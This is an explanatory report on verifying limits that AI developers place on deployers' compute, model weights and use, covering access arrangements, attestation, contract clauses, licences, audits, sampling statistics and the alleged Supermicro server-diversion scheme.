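# Verifying limits on AI compute and model weights held by downstream deployers

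## What does a developer hand to a client, and what can it try to limit?

A company that trains a large AI model often lets other organisations use it, usually on conditions. These may specify where the model runs, who may use it, whether anyone may alter it, or how much computing power the organisation may use. Some organisations run the model on machines that the company neither owns nor operates, so the company needs another way to learn whether they keep to the terms. Verification here means obtaining evidence that they do.

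The developer is the organisation that trained the model and sets the limits. The deployer, or client, runs the model or offers it to users under those limits. A supplier is a chip maker or cloud company that provides the computing power, and it may set its own limits.

Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes a model's weights as the values it learns during training. They are stored as a very large file of numbers, and anyone with a readable copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help. Running the model to produce outputs is called inference. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour, including what it refuses to do. Both use compute, the arithmetic that chips perform, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition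 or multiplication.

Model weights are easy to copy without changing the original, whereas chips are expensive, take up room and draw power, and this difference affects how limits on each can be checked. A client may receive only the model's answers, an encrypted copy of the weights that only certain chips can open, or the unencrypted weights. What the developer can try to limit depends on which of these it hands over.

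### Five arrangements

*Structured access* (2022) treats control over use as something a developer can design. It shifted attention from which information about a model to publish to how to structure access to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts the options by what the user gets, from a chatbot application, through programmatic access, to weights, data and code that anyone may download. Who operates the machines matters just as much for verification, and adding that distinction gives five arrangements.

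In the first, the developer runs the model itself and the client's software sends it requests through an application programming interface (API). According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can then monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke a customer's access and discontinue the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) also lists user tracking as a feature of this kind of access.

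A developer that hosts a model may still be unable to see how customers use it. In September 2026 the Canadian company Cohere said that it could no longer read customers' data in Model Vault, a service it sells for running its models. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere plans to publish the software behind the service so that independent auditors can check that it does not log or leak data. A developer that cannot read its customers' data can presumably still close their accounts.

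In the second arrangement, a cloud company operates the machines, though to the customer this can look almost the same as the first. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells Anthropic's Claude models both ways, and Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Platform on AWS* compares them. In Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic operates the machines, sets the quotas and processes the prompts and answers, while AWS handles logins and billing. In Amazon Bedrock, AWS does all of this, and Anthropic recommends Bedrock to customers who need AWS to be the only company processing their data. Anthropic's agreement with AWS then determines what Anthropic can learn about a Bedrock customer.

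In the third, the machines sit in the client's building and a vendor runs them. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), published on 2 December, announced the first offer of Claude on these terms. The client provides space and power, and AWS installs and operates the equipment and meets security requirements that Anthropic set. Amazon claims that its operators have no access during inference and that model providers have no access to customer content. HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始* (2026), a repost of a report by the Japanese site Gigazine, adds that automated safety checks run inside the client's data centre but system management and software updates pass through an AWS region outside it, which would give AWS a continuing connection to the equipment.

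The fourth arrangement relies on trusted execution environments and attestation. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the chip and the software it is running. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the signing key in the company's recent chips is put into the silicon at manufacture and never leaves it. The demand for both comes from mutual distrust. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains that the model's owner cannot trust the administrator of someone else's machine not to copy the model, and the data's owner trusts neither the model's owner nor the administrator with the data.

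With these tools, a developer can send encrypted weights to hardware that the client controls. In the design NVIDIA offers to model vendors, a service checks the attestation before it releases the decryption key, and the developer sees neither inputs nor outputs. NVIDIA, which also sells the chips, says the developer "retains exclusive control" of the weights, but that control depends on how well the chips resist attacks by their owner.

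The last option is to hand over readable weights, which the client can open, copy and change. The developer then loses every control listed above for that copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that the holder can fine-tune the model, remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper hardware and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge. A developer can still restrict who may download the weights, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* adds that the hardware needed for a large model is also a barrier. Neither gives the developer any control over a client who has both the file and the hardware.

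The order follows who physically holds the machines and the weights file, which is a rough guide to how much power the developer has over its client. A developer that controls the key to sealed weights may have more direct control than one that must ask a cloud company to act. A developer can also offer the same model under several arrangements at once. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of Alibaba, which publishes weights of its Qwen models and also sells hosted access to them. If Alibaba cuts off a hosted customer, the customer can download the published weights and run those instead.

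### What a limit can cover

Developers set limits of at least seven kinds:

- Location: Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, reports that Claude Fable, one of the models in the AWS offer, is available in only a limited number of regions.
- Number of copies: a contract might, for instance, allow a bank one working copy and one backup.
- Modification: Meta's community licence for Llama 3.1 sets its own conditions on adapting and redistributing the model. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can also download, carries the much more permissive MIT licence.
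- Users: OpenAI (2026) offers GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, through AWS to eligible customers only.
- Purpose: a new customer of Claude Platform on AWS must state its intended use and accept Anthropic's Usage Policy.
- Amount of compute: on the same platform Anthropic sets rate limits and quotas, which cap how much inference a customer can draw.
- Duration: an AI agent on that platform can work for up to six hours without any input from a user, after which the session needs fresh authentication.

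Limits on location, copies and modification concern the weights file, but a limit on purpose concerns what people intend to do with the model's answers, which no measurement of a chip can reveal. A machine can produce good evidence that it is running an unmodified model, but no evidence of whether its user is defending a network or attacking one.

Even a limit that can be verified may not serve its purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly about rules between states, observes that even solid proof that someone trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations does not show whether the threshold addresses the danger that prompted it.

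### Monitoring, verification, prevention and enforcement

Suppose a contract allows a client to run a model only in its data centre in Frankfurt. Monitoring means observing how the model is used, for example by receiving logs of requests and checking where they come from. Verification means having evidence that the limit holds, such as an inspector's report that the machines are where the client says they are. Prevention means making a breach impossible, for example by never releasing a decryption key to a machine outside that data centre. Enforcement is the response to a breach, such as suspending the client's account or filing a lawsuit.

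A developer can have the power to block a client's use of a model, the ability to see that use, or the legal right to sue over it, without having the others. People often confuse the three, partly because an API provides most of them together. Under the AWS offer of December 2026, Anthropic cannot read the client's prompts, but the safety checks that Gigazine describes may still block some of them. The developer of a downloadable model can sue over a breach of the licence but has no means of its own to detect one. Logs show the requests that passed through the logged system but do not cover a second system running alongside it.

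Baker and colleagues define verification as checking that all parties follow agreed rules, and they warn about tools that combine it with enforcement. A device that can both report on a chip and switch it off gives its controller a great deal of power, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement step. They also note that a party in breach may refuse to cooperate with a check. An agreement can address this by making refusal itself a violation, and a commercial contract could do the same.

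The table sets the five arrangements against what the developer can see and what it can stop.

| Arrangement | Who operates the machines | What the developer can observe | What the developer can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Developer | Accounts, volumes, requests and answers, unless it has given up access to content | Any request or account; it can also change or withdraw the model |
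| Model hosted by a cloud company | Cloud company | Whatever the cloud company agrees to pass on | The supply of new models; individual users only through the cloud company |
| Vendor-run system in the client's building | Vendor | No prompts or answers; operating data if the vendor shares it | Uses that built-in checks catch; the service as a whole only through the vendor |
| Sealed weights on the client's hardware | Client | Attestations when the model starts; no inputs or outputs | Starting the model on unapproved hardware or software; later starts, by withholding the key |
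| Readable weights | Client | Nothing, unless the client reports it or the model's outputs become visible | Nothing by technical means; it can go to court |

In the second and third rows, what the developer can limit depends heavily on its contracts with the company that runs the machines. To cut off one misbehaving customer of a cloud service, the developer needs a contractual right to demand it and a cloud company willing to comply.

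### Positive and negative claims

"This machine runs this model" is a positive claim about one object in one place, so a single piece of sound evidence can settle it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one way to get that evidence, in which a trusted execution environment computes a hash of the weights and of the code that runs them. A hash is a short number derived from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the number. If the hash at deployment matches the one from an earlier safety evaluation, the deployed model is the one evaluators tested. In mid-2025 the paper described the method as close to production but still one to four years away, and expressed doubt that existing AI chips could be made secure enough for it.

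To verify that no other copy of the weights exists, a developer would have to rule out copies on every disk and machine anywhere, including those it has never heard of. Matching hashes from a thousand machines that report accurately don't prove anything about another machine. Copying also leaves no trace in the original file, and a copy on an unplugged disk draws no power and sends no traffic that a monitor could detect.

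Compute offers a partial way round the problem, because a set of chips can do only a limited amount of work in a given time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips issue receipts for the work they do. Adding up the receipts can then support a claim that a client has not done something, such as train a model above some FLOP threshold. The paper calls this compute accounting, a term it takes from Baker and colleagues. For example, 100 chips can provide 72,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If sound receipts for permitted work cover all 72,000, those chips had no time left for a secret training run.

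Checking what known chips do doesn't rule out a copy of the model running on hidden ones. Baker and colleagues separate accounting for all the work of known data centres from making sure that nobody has hidden ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record what a known cluster of machines does, but places undeclared compute "fully outside of the scope" of its work. Baker and colleagues have in mind thousands of chips working for months, which are hard to hide. Someone running one illicit copy of a model for a few users needs only a small fraction of that, so a stray copy is harder to detect.

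A developer cannot show that no client has a readable copy of the weights by counting copies, because there is no known total to check the count against. The best it can do is show that the weights left its own servers only in sealed form, and that every chip that ever opened them was genuine and running approved software. Even then, the conclusion that no client has a readable copy assumes that nobody broke into any of those chips, and attestation cannot establish this by itself. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), which covers the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard for sealed weights from the security company OPAQUE, reports that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the authorised chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's key. A single failure at any step, at any time, is enough to release a readable copy,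 and later attestations from uncompromised machines will not reveal it.

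## What do contracts and licences require of the client?

The clearest public example of a contractual limit on compute is in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and is both its supplier and its client. It sells OpenAI computing power through its cloud service, Azure, and holds a licence to use OpenAI's technology in its own products.

Until October 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its own. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the agreement also capped the size of the models Microsoft could train. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called this "a big limitation" for a company of its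 scale.

OpenAI and Microsoft jointly announced new terms on 28 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Under these terms, Microsoft may now pursue AGI alone or with others, but if it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI has declared AGI, "the models will be subject to compute thresholds". The companies described the thresholds only as much larger than the systems then used to train leading models.

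An outsider could not check this limit from the public text, which gives no number or unit. The "size" of a system could mean how many chips it has, how fast they run, or how many operations they perform over a whole training run. The press account of the earlier cap is no clearer. Goldman and Kahn describe its unit first as calculations per second, which is a speed, and then as an approximation of the cumulative computing power used in training, which is a total. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations per second completes about 8.6 × 10²⁶ in 100 days. A cluster half as fast reaches the same total in 200 days, so a cap on speed would allow it to train the same model.

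The companies also did not say what happens if Microsoft reaches a threshold, for instance whether it must stop, ask permission or pay. They did not name anyone to count the compute, although the same announcement said an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The contract may cover all of this, but it is not public.

OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement on 27 February 2026 that the October terms still applied, but changed those terms two months later. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the "AGI clause", which could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI's (2026) announcement of 27 April, which Microsoft published in the same words, mentions neither AGI nor compute thresholds.

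The companies' statements therefore do not show whether the thresholds still apply. The thresholds applied only until OpenAI declared AGI, so they may have ended with the AGI clause. If they survived, no declaration can now end them, and they may last as long as Microsoft's licence. The length of that licence is also unclear, because the companies give it as "through 2032" while The Irish Times reports that Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence after 2032.

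If the thresholds did survive, they may now cover fewer models. The October thresholds applied only to models built with OpenAI's intellectual property, and OpenAI told reporters that it was winding down transfers of frontier research to Microsoft, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products. Anyone checking such a limit would have to establish where a model's methods came from as well as how much compute went into it. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* describes one of Microsoft's own models, MAI-Thinking-1, as an option that customers can run without calling OpenAI's API, but this does not show whether the engineers who trained it drew on confidential methods from OpenAI.

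### Writing a limit that someone can check

A contract can require the client to produce evidence that the developer would otherwise lack. The draft below, which is an illustration and not legal advice, limits how much compute a client may use to change a model or copy its abilities.

> 1. **Limit.** In any calendar month the Client and its affiliates shall use no more than 2 × 10²³ FLOP in total to train, fine-tune or distil the Model or any model derived from it. The Client shall count FLOP as each chip's peak rate, at the numerical precision in use, multiplied by the time the chip spends assigned to that work.
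> 2. **Records.** The Client shall keep, for 24 months, an inventory of its chips and the job logs from which an auditor can recompute the total.
> 3. **Reports.** The Client shall report the total to the Developer within ten days of the end of each month.
> 4. **Audit.** On ten days' notice, an independent auditor may inspect the records and the machines. Refusing access is a breach.
> 5. **Subcontractors.** The Client may allow a subcontractor to run the Model only if the subcontractor accepts paragraphs 1 to 4 in writing. The subcontractor's use counts towards the limit, and the Client is liable for the subcontractor's breaches.
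> 6. **Suspension.** If the Client exceeds the limit, misses a report or refuses an audit, the Developer may suspend access, updates and the release of decryption keys.
> 7. **Deletion.** When the agreement ends, the Client shall delete every copy of the Model and of any model derived from it within 14 days, and a named officer shall certify this in writing.
> 8. **Damages.** For each 10²² FLOP above the limit, the Client shall pay the sum set out in the schedule.

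The second sentence of paragraph 1 matters because the method of counting operations can decide whether a client has broken the limit. Suppose a client spends a 30-day month fine-tuning on 100 chips, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second. At the peak rate, their 72,000 chip-hours come to about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over the limit. But chips rarely work at their peak. If these averaged 40 per cent of it, they performed only about 1.0 × 10²³ operations, roughly half of what the contract allows. Without an agreed method of counting, the developer could allege a breach and the client could deny it, both with correct arithmetic. The draft uses the peak rate because an auditor can calculate the total from an inventory and a log. This overstates the work the chips did, so the parties have to set a higher limit than they would for operations actually performed.

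The same paragraph closes other loopholes. It sets a monthly total, which counts all training runs together, because a limit on each run would let the client split one large run into several small ones. It names affiliates so that the client cannot avoid the limit by moving the work to a sister company. It also names distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers. A clause that mentioned only fine-tuning would not cover distillation, because distillation leaves the original weights unchanged.

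A looser version might read: "The Client shall make only reasonable use of compute in customising the Model, and shall provide information on request." Even with perfect logs, an auditor could not tell whether a client had broken this promise, because it gives no figure to compare them with. The client could argue that distillation is not customising. It could also answer a request for information with a one-page summary, and delete the underlying logs before the developer asked for them, without breaking any term.

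Some limits depend on a judgement that logs cannot settle, so the parties need someone to make it. The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft was one example. Their October 2025 agreement added the expert panel, but six months later they reportedly dropped the clause, evidently because both had found its vague trigger hard to work with. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told reporters that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty", according to The Irish Times.

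A monthly report is only the client's own account of what it did, but it commits the client to a figure that an auditor can later compare with the logs. A client that wants to cheat therefore has to falsify both the report and the logs. The audit paragraph treats refusing an audit as a breach because, as Baker and colleagues argued, a client with something to hide would otherwise refuse.

Paragraph 5 deals with the problem that a contract generally binds only its parties. A client often runs a model on machines that belong to a cloud company, which may also hold the logs. If the cloud company has promised the developer nothing, the developer cannot demand the logs from it. Requiring the client to pass on the same terms gives the client a reason to choose a host that will cooperate.

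How well each remedy works depends on the arrangement. Suspension does little against a client with readable weights, because its copy keeps working without updates or support. A certificate of deletion cannot prove that no copy survives, but a named person signs it, which makes a lie riskier for that person and easier to sue over.

The loss from an overrun is hard to prove, because a client that used twice its allowance may have caused no visible harm, so the parties often agree in advance on a sum to be paid. Courts in England and the United States may refuse to enforce that sum if they regard it as a penalty. In *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked whether the sum was out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the party enforcing it. A charge that rises with the size of the overrun is easier to defend than one very large sum for any breach.

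### What public licences contain

Someone who downloads open weights accepts the licence that comes with them, without negotiation. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) examined licences on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Open-source licences, which allow almost any use, covered 61.5 per cent of the models. Another 12.1 per cent carried Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which prohibit certain uses.

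Several large developers write their own licence terms. The table compares the licences for Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 3, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Devstral 2, a coding model from the French company Mistral. Developers change their terms between releases, and Mistral has issued many other models under ordinary open-source licences.

| Release | Ceiling on users or revenue | Effect of exceeding it | Audit right | Termination |
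|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model | The company must ask Meta for a separate licence | None | Meta may terminate for breach; the user must then delete the model |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | None | Not applicable | None | Google may terminate for breach; the user must then delete all copies |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue, for a commercial product | The product must display the name "Kimi K2" prominently | None | Not spelled out |
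| Devstral 2 (2025) | $20 million monthly revenue, for the whole company | The licence gives the company no rights | None | Not spelled out |

None of these licences lets the developer inspect anything, so how well a ceiling can work depends on what outsiders can see. Meta's is the easiest to check because very few companies have 700 million monthly users, and those that do tend to publish the figure. It is based only on user numbers in the month before the release, so a company that passed 700 million afterwards would not need a new licence for that version.

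Moonshot's ceiling is lower and applies to a product, whose revenue a private company may never disclose. Above the ceiling, the product must display the name Kimi K2. Anyone can check the interface for the name, but the interface doesn't show whether a product without it runs on Kimi K2. Mistral's ceiling applies to a company's worldwide revenue, which listed companies publish, but someone still has to learn first that the company uses the model.

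Google's terms for Gemma 3 also reserve a right to restrict use remotely, which has little practical effect on a downloaded copy.

### How far people follow licence terms

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), the largest measurement of compliance, examines "license drift", the loss of licence obligations as material passes from datasets to models and from models to applications. By April 2025, the researchers had collected information on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face.

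To see what happened further downstream, they searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for Python files that name any of 9,112 popular models. Because a file may mention a model only in a comment, they analysed the structure of each file and looked for about 11,000 patterns of code that run a model. That left 136,375 repositories, or code projects, using 6,999 different models. They then used a scanning program to identify the licences in each repository and a table of rules to check whether those licences conflicted with the model's own licence.

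The rules flagged 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and a repository, or 35.5 per cent. Licences written specially for machine-learning models were kept least often. Only 0.4 per cent of links from models under these licences led to a repository with a licence of the same type, and most of the rest led to repositories under permissive licences such as MIT. For models under non-commercial licences, 6.7 per cent of links kept the restriction.

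The share of conflicts depends on which compatibility rules are applied. It fell to 1.1 per cent when Jewitt and colleagues used a table from an earlier study, and to 3.2 per cent with one from the European Commission. They argue that those tables miss duties peculiar to AI licences, above all a common requirement that an application include the model's original terms even when its own code has a different licence. That criticism is fair, but many programs contain only a model's name and download the weights from Hugging Face when they run. The programmer then distributes no weights, and it is debatable whether a duty to pass on the licence applies. The true rate of legal breach could therefore be well below 35.5 per cent.

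Many of the conflicts also look like carelessness. The researchers calculated that the repository's owner could resolve 86.4 per cent of them by choosing a different licence. The study compares licence labels, so a correctly labelled repository might still be used for a forbidden purpose, and a mislabelled one might be used only in ways the model's developer would accept. It does not estimate how many companies exceed a ceiling on users, revenue or compute.

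Publishers neglect licence paperwork too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 items on Hugging Face that major organisations had labelled with permissive licences. Only seven, or 1.5 per cent, came with both the licence text and a copyright notice. None of the 133 from Meta or the 116 from Google had both. Permissive licences require little, so the immediate harm is small, but downstream users may never see the terms that supposedly apply to them.

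An older case involved someone ignoring a restriction on purpose. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutions under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Llama into a tool for military intelligence work. Meta's acceptable use policy prohibited military use, and the company called the work unauthorised. The evidence came from the researchers' own published paper. Meta had no practical way to withdraw the model from them, and suing researchers for a foreign army was unlikely to achieve that either.

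### Whether the terms are enforceable

A developer can sue a client for breaking a signed contract, whatever the legal status of the weights. But the developer usually needs a property right, most obviously copyright, to sue someone who never signed anything. Whether copyright covers model weights appears unsettled in the United States.

The case against copyright in model weights starts with their lack of a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court confirmed that copyright requires one, but an optimisation procedure sets the billions of numbers in a weights file by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the model's errors. The cost of training does not help the developer's claim, because the US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that labour and expense alone do not qualify a work for copyright.

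Developers can reply that people make many creative choices in selecting the training data, designing the model and deciding what behaviour to reward. US law protects an original selection or arrangement of material even when the material itself has no protection. Developers can also point to the broad US definition of a computer program, as instructions used "directly or indirectly" in a computer to bring about a result. But a dataset may be protected as a creative selection of texts without any of that creativity carrying over to the weights, and one can describe weights as data that a program reads, not as instructions. The developer's position may be better in the United Kingdom, where the 1988 copyright act treats whoever made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, though lawyers dispute how this fits with the requirement of originality.

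Whether copyright covers model weights matters most when a client breaks its contract and passes the weights to a third party. If copyright applies, the third party needs permission to copy the weights, even if it has never seen the licence. Without copyright, the developer would have to show that the third party had agreed to its terms. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court accepted that someone who ignores the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright as well as break a contract.

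Courts have reached different conclusions about what counts as agreeing to a licence. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court held a buyer to licence terms inside a software box because he had a chance to read them and return the product. The court added that someone who found a copy in the street would be restricted by copyright but not bound by the licence. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), another appeals court refused to enforce terms that users could download the software without seeing. A developer is therefore in a stronger position if its website makes people accept a licence before they download weights than if the site merely links to the licence. Someone who gets the weights from an unofficial copy with no licence attached seems much more like the person who found a copy in the street.

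Trade-secret law can also protect weights that the developer has kept confidential. It does not require a human author, and in the United States the owner can sue a third party who acquires a secret knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect the secret, so access restrictions, audit rights and deletion duties can help a developer in court even if it never uses them. Trade-secret law does not protect weights that the developer has published, because they are no longer secret.

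## What can audits and inspections establish?

An auditor checks a client's reports by directly examining records and machines and questioning people. Suppose a client runs a developer's model from readable weights on 1,250 servers, each with eight chips, in two data centres. Its contract names those two sites, allows one stored copy of the weights and one backup, and caps the compute the client may use for fine-tuning. The contract also lets the developer audit the client, and the developer appoints an independent auditor.

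The two sides first agree on the scope: which companies in the client's group, which sites, which limits and which months. A scope that covered only "production systems" would leave out a research cluster, where engineers are most likely to fine-tune the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that train leading models, calls this an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. The scope also has to define what counts as a copy of the weights, because every group of servers that runs the model holds them in its memory.

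The auditor then takes an inventory. The client supplies a list of its servers, with serial numbers, and a list of the places where it stores the weights. The auditor compares the server list with other companies' records, such as the chip supplier's sales records. Usually, nobody outside the client has kept a record of the copies of the weights, so the auditor can't check that list the same way.

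Access logs record who opened the weights file, when and from which machine. If the client stores the weights encrypted, its key records also show each time someone obtained the decryption key. Each entry should match something the client had a reason to do. If someone read the whole file when no server was loading the model, the client has to explain the read. The auditor also looks for gaps and asks who can edit the logs, since an administrator who copies the weights may be able to delete the entry.

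Interviews help show whether people follow the written procedures. An auditor might ask several engineers separately how they load the model onto a replacement server. One of them may mention a copy on a shared drive that the client left off its list.

On site, the auditor picks servers at random from the list, finds them in the racks and checks that each is the right machine running the declared software. The final report should set out what the auditor examined, what was wrong and which assumptions the conclusion depends on. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically once a key assumption stops being true, as would happen here if the client opened a third data centre.

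### Self-certification, SOC 2 and physical inspection

Developers often accept less than a full audit. In self-certification, an officer of the client signs a statement that the client has kept to the limits. The statement is evidence only of what the client is willing to claim in writing, although an honest client may find its own mistakes while preparing it.

In a SOC 2 report, the usual third-party report on a company's security, an outside accountant tests the company's controls, which are procedures such as closing an employee's account when they leave. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023) has four parts: an assertion by the company's management, a description of its system, the accountant's report, and the tests with their results. According to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*,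 a Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one point in time, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over 6 to 18 months.

These reports come with conditions. In its Type 2 report, the British cloud company ANS (2025) asserts that its controls worked from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025 and gave "reasonable assurance" that it met its commitments. The assertion holds only if certain controls at its subcontractors and customers also worked.

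A bigger problem for a developer is that the accountant tests controls against criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy (U.S. Department of Labor, 2022), which may not cover the contract's limits. A client could use ten times its compute allowance for fine-tuning and still have a clean report if none of the tested controls dealt with that allowance. The developer can ask the client to have the accountant test the contract's limits as well. Even then, a SOC 2 report is better evidence that a company protects files from outsiders and careless staff than that its managers have not copied the weights themselves, because those managers write the description of the system and may be able to override its controls.

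A physical inspection is direct evidence that certain machines were in a certain place on a certain day. If the inspector switches them on, it can also show what software they run. It provides little evidence of what they ran the week before, and none about machines elsewhere.

### How many machines to check

Inspectors rarely have time to check every machine. Suppose a share *f* of the declared servers is missing or misused. One random check misses the problem with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one bad server is therefore:

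1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a fraction *f* of servers has a problem, an auditor needs roughly 3/*f* random checks for about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. That means 59 checks when *f* is 5 per cent, 299 when it is 1 per cent and 2,995 when it is 0.1 per cent. The total number of servers hardly matters when it is large. In a small group, the auditor needs fewer checks because each good server checked leaves fewer to search. If five servers out of 100 are missing, checking 45 different ones gives the same chance of finding the problem.

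If 59 checks find nothing wrong, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of the servers would fail the check. For this client, 5 per cent is about 60 servers, holding about 500 chips in total, which is enough to run many extra copies of a large model. If chips disappear a whole server at a time, checking all eight chips in one server counts as only one check. An auditor who examined 64 chips in eight servers would therefore have only a 34 per cent chance of finding a problem that affected 5 per cent of the servers.

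The formula assumes that the list is complete, that the auditor chooses servers at random, and that the auditor can recognise a bad one. If the auditor recognises a bad server only with probability *d*, the chance of finding one falls to 1 − (1 − *df*)ⁿ. When *d* is one half and 5 per cent of servers are bad, 59 checks have about a 78 per cent chance of finding one. When *d* is zero, the auditor will find none, however many checks are made and even if every server on the list is bad.

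### The Supermicro servers

US prosecutors allege that smugglers used fake servers in this way to deceive Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 they charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The three allegedly broke the US ban on exporting advanced AI chips to China without a licence. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, states that every fact in it is an allegation.

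According to the department, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Many of them allegedly went on to China in unmarked boxes. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working "dummy" servers where the company claimed to be storing the real ones. Supermicro's auditors allegedly saw some of these dummies in a rented warehouse in August 2025.

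The defendants allegedly reused some of the dummies for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Prosecutors claim that Sun and another broker prepared by using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial is scheduled for March 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). Chang had not appeared in court by the time of Sun's plea (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). No court has yet tested the allegations against Liaw and Chang, and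 Supermicro is not a defendant.

If the allegations are true, the list of servers was the most reliable part of these checks. Supermicro had built and sold the machines, so it knew how many there should be. That would explain the dummy servers, since an empty warehouse would have exposed the scheme.

The auditors' choice of what to examine was much less sound. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports allegations from the indictment that Chang worked with the customer's executives to manage access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. He also allegedly helped to produce false leases to make it appear that the customer had enough data-centre space for its purchases. The broadcaster KION adds that one auditor was allegedly being entertained elsewhere at the customer's expense and received photographs and videos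 of the dummies from Sun. If so, the auditor relied on images chosen by the other side rather than a random sample.

The inspectors allegedly failed to identify the servers correctly because they relied on stickers, which anyone can move. The dummy servers were not working machines, so an inspector who plugged in a few would probably have exposed them. Attestation, in which each chip signs a fresh random number, is a stronger test. Remote checks of chip location use the same method.

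False labels can also hide real chips. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that, in a separate case, prosecutors charged Fanyue Gong with hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". An inspector who relied on labels to find Nvidia chips would have missed them. An undercover agent watched the relabelling, and federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day.

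In an earlier review at Supermicro, in 2024, a board member examined 11 export transactions and also found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls. Gerut points out that, according to court records, the alleged scheme was already under way. Even a random sample of 11 transactions with reliable paperwork would have had a 95 per cent chance of revealing the scheme only if it affected at least about 24 per cent of transactions. Prosecutors also allege that the paperwork was false.

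Supermicro (2026) announced in August that its next investigation had not found that the company "directly sold export-controlled products to known restricted parties or locations". The exact wording matters because the alleged route to China ran through an intermediary, so this finding and the indictment could both be true.

### Why an audit cannot certify deletion

Copying a model's weights takes only minutes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. A network link that carries 10 gigabits per second can transfer this in about 13 minutes. The file also fits on a portable drive.

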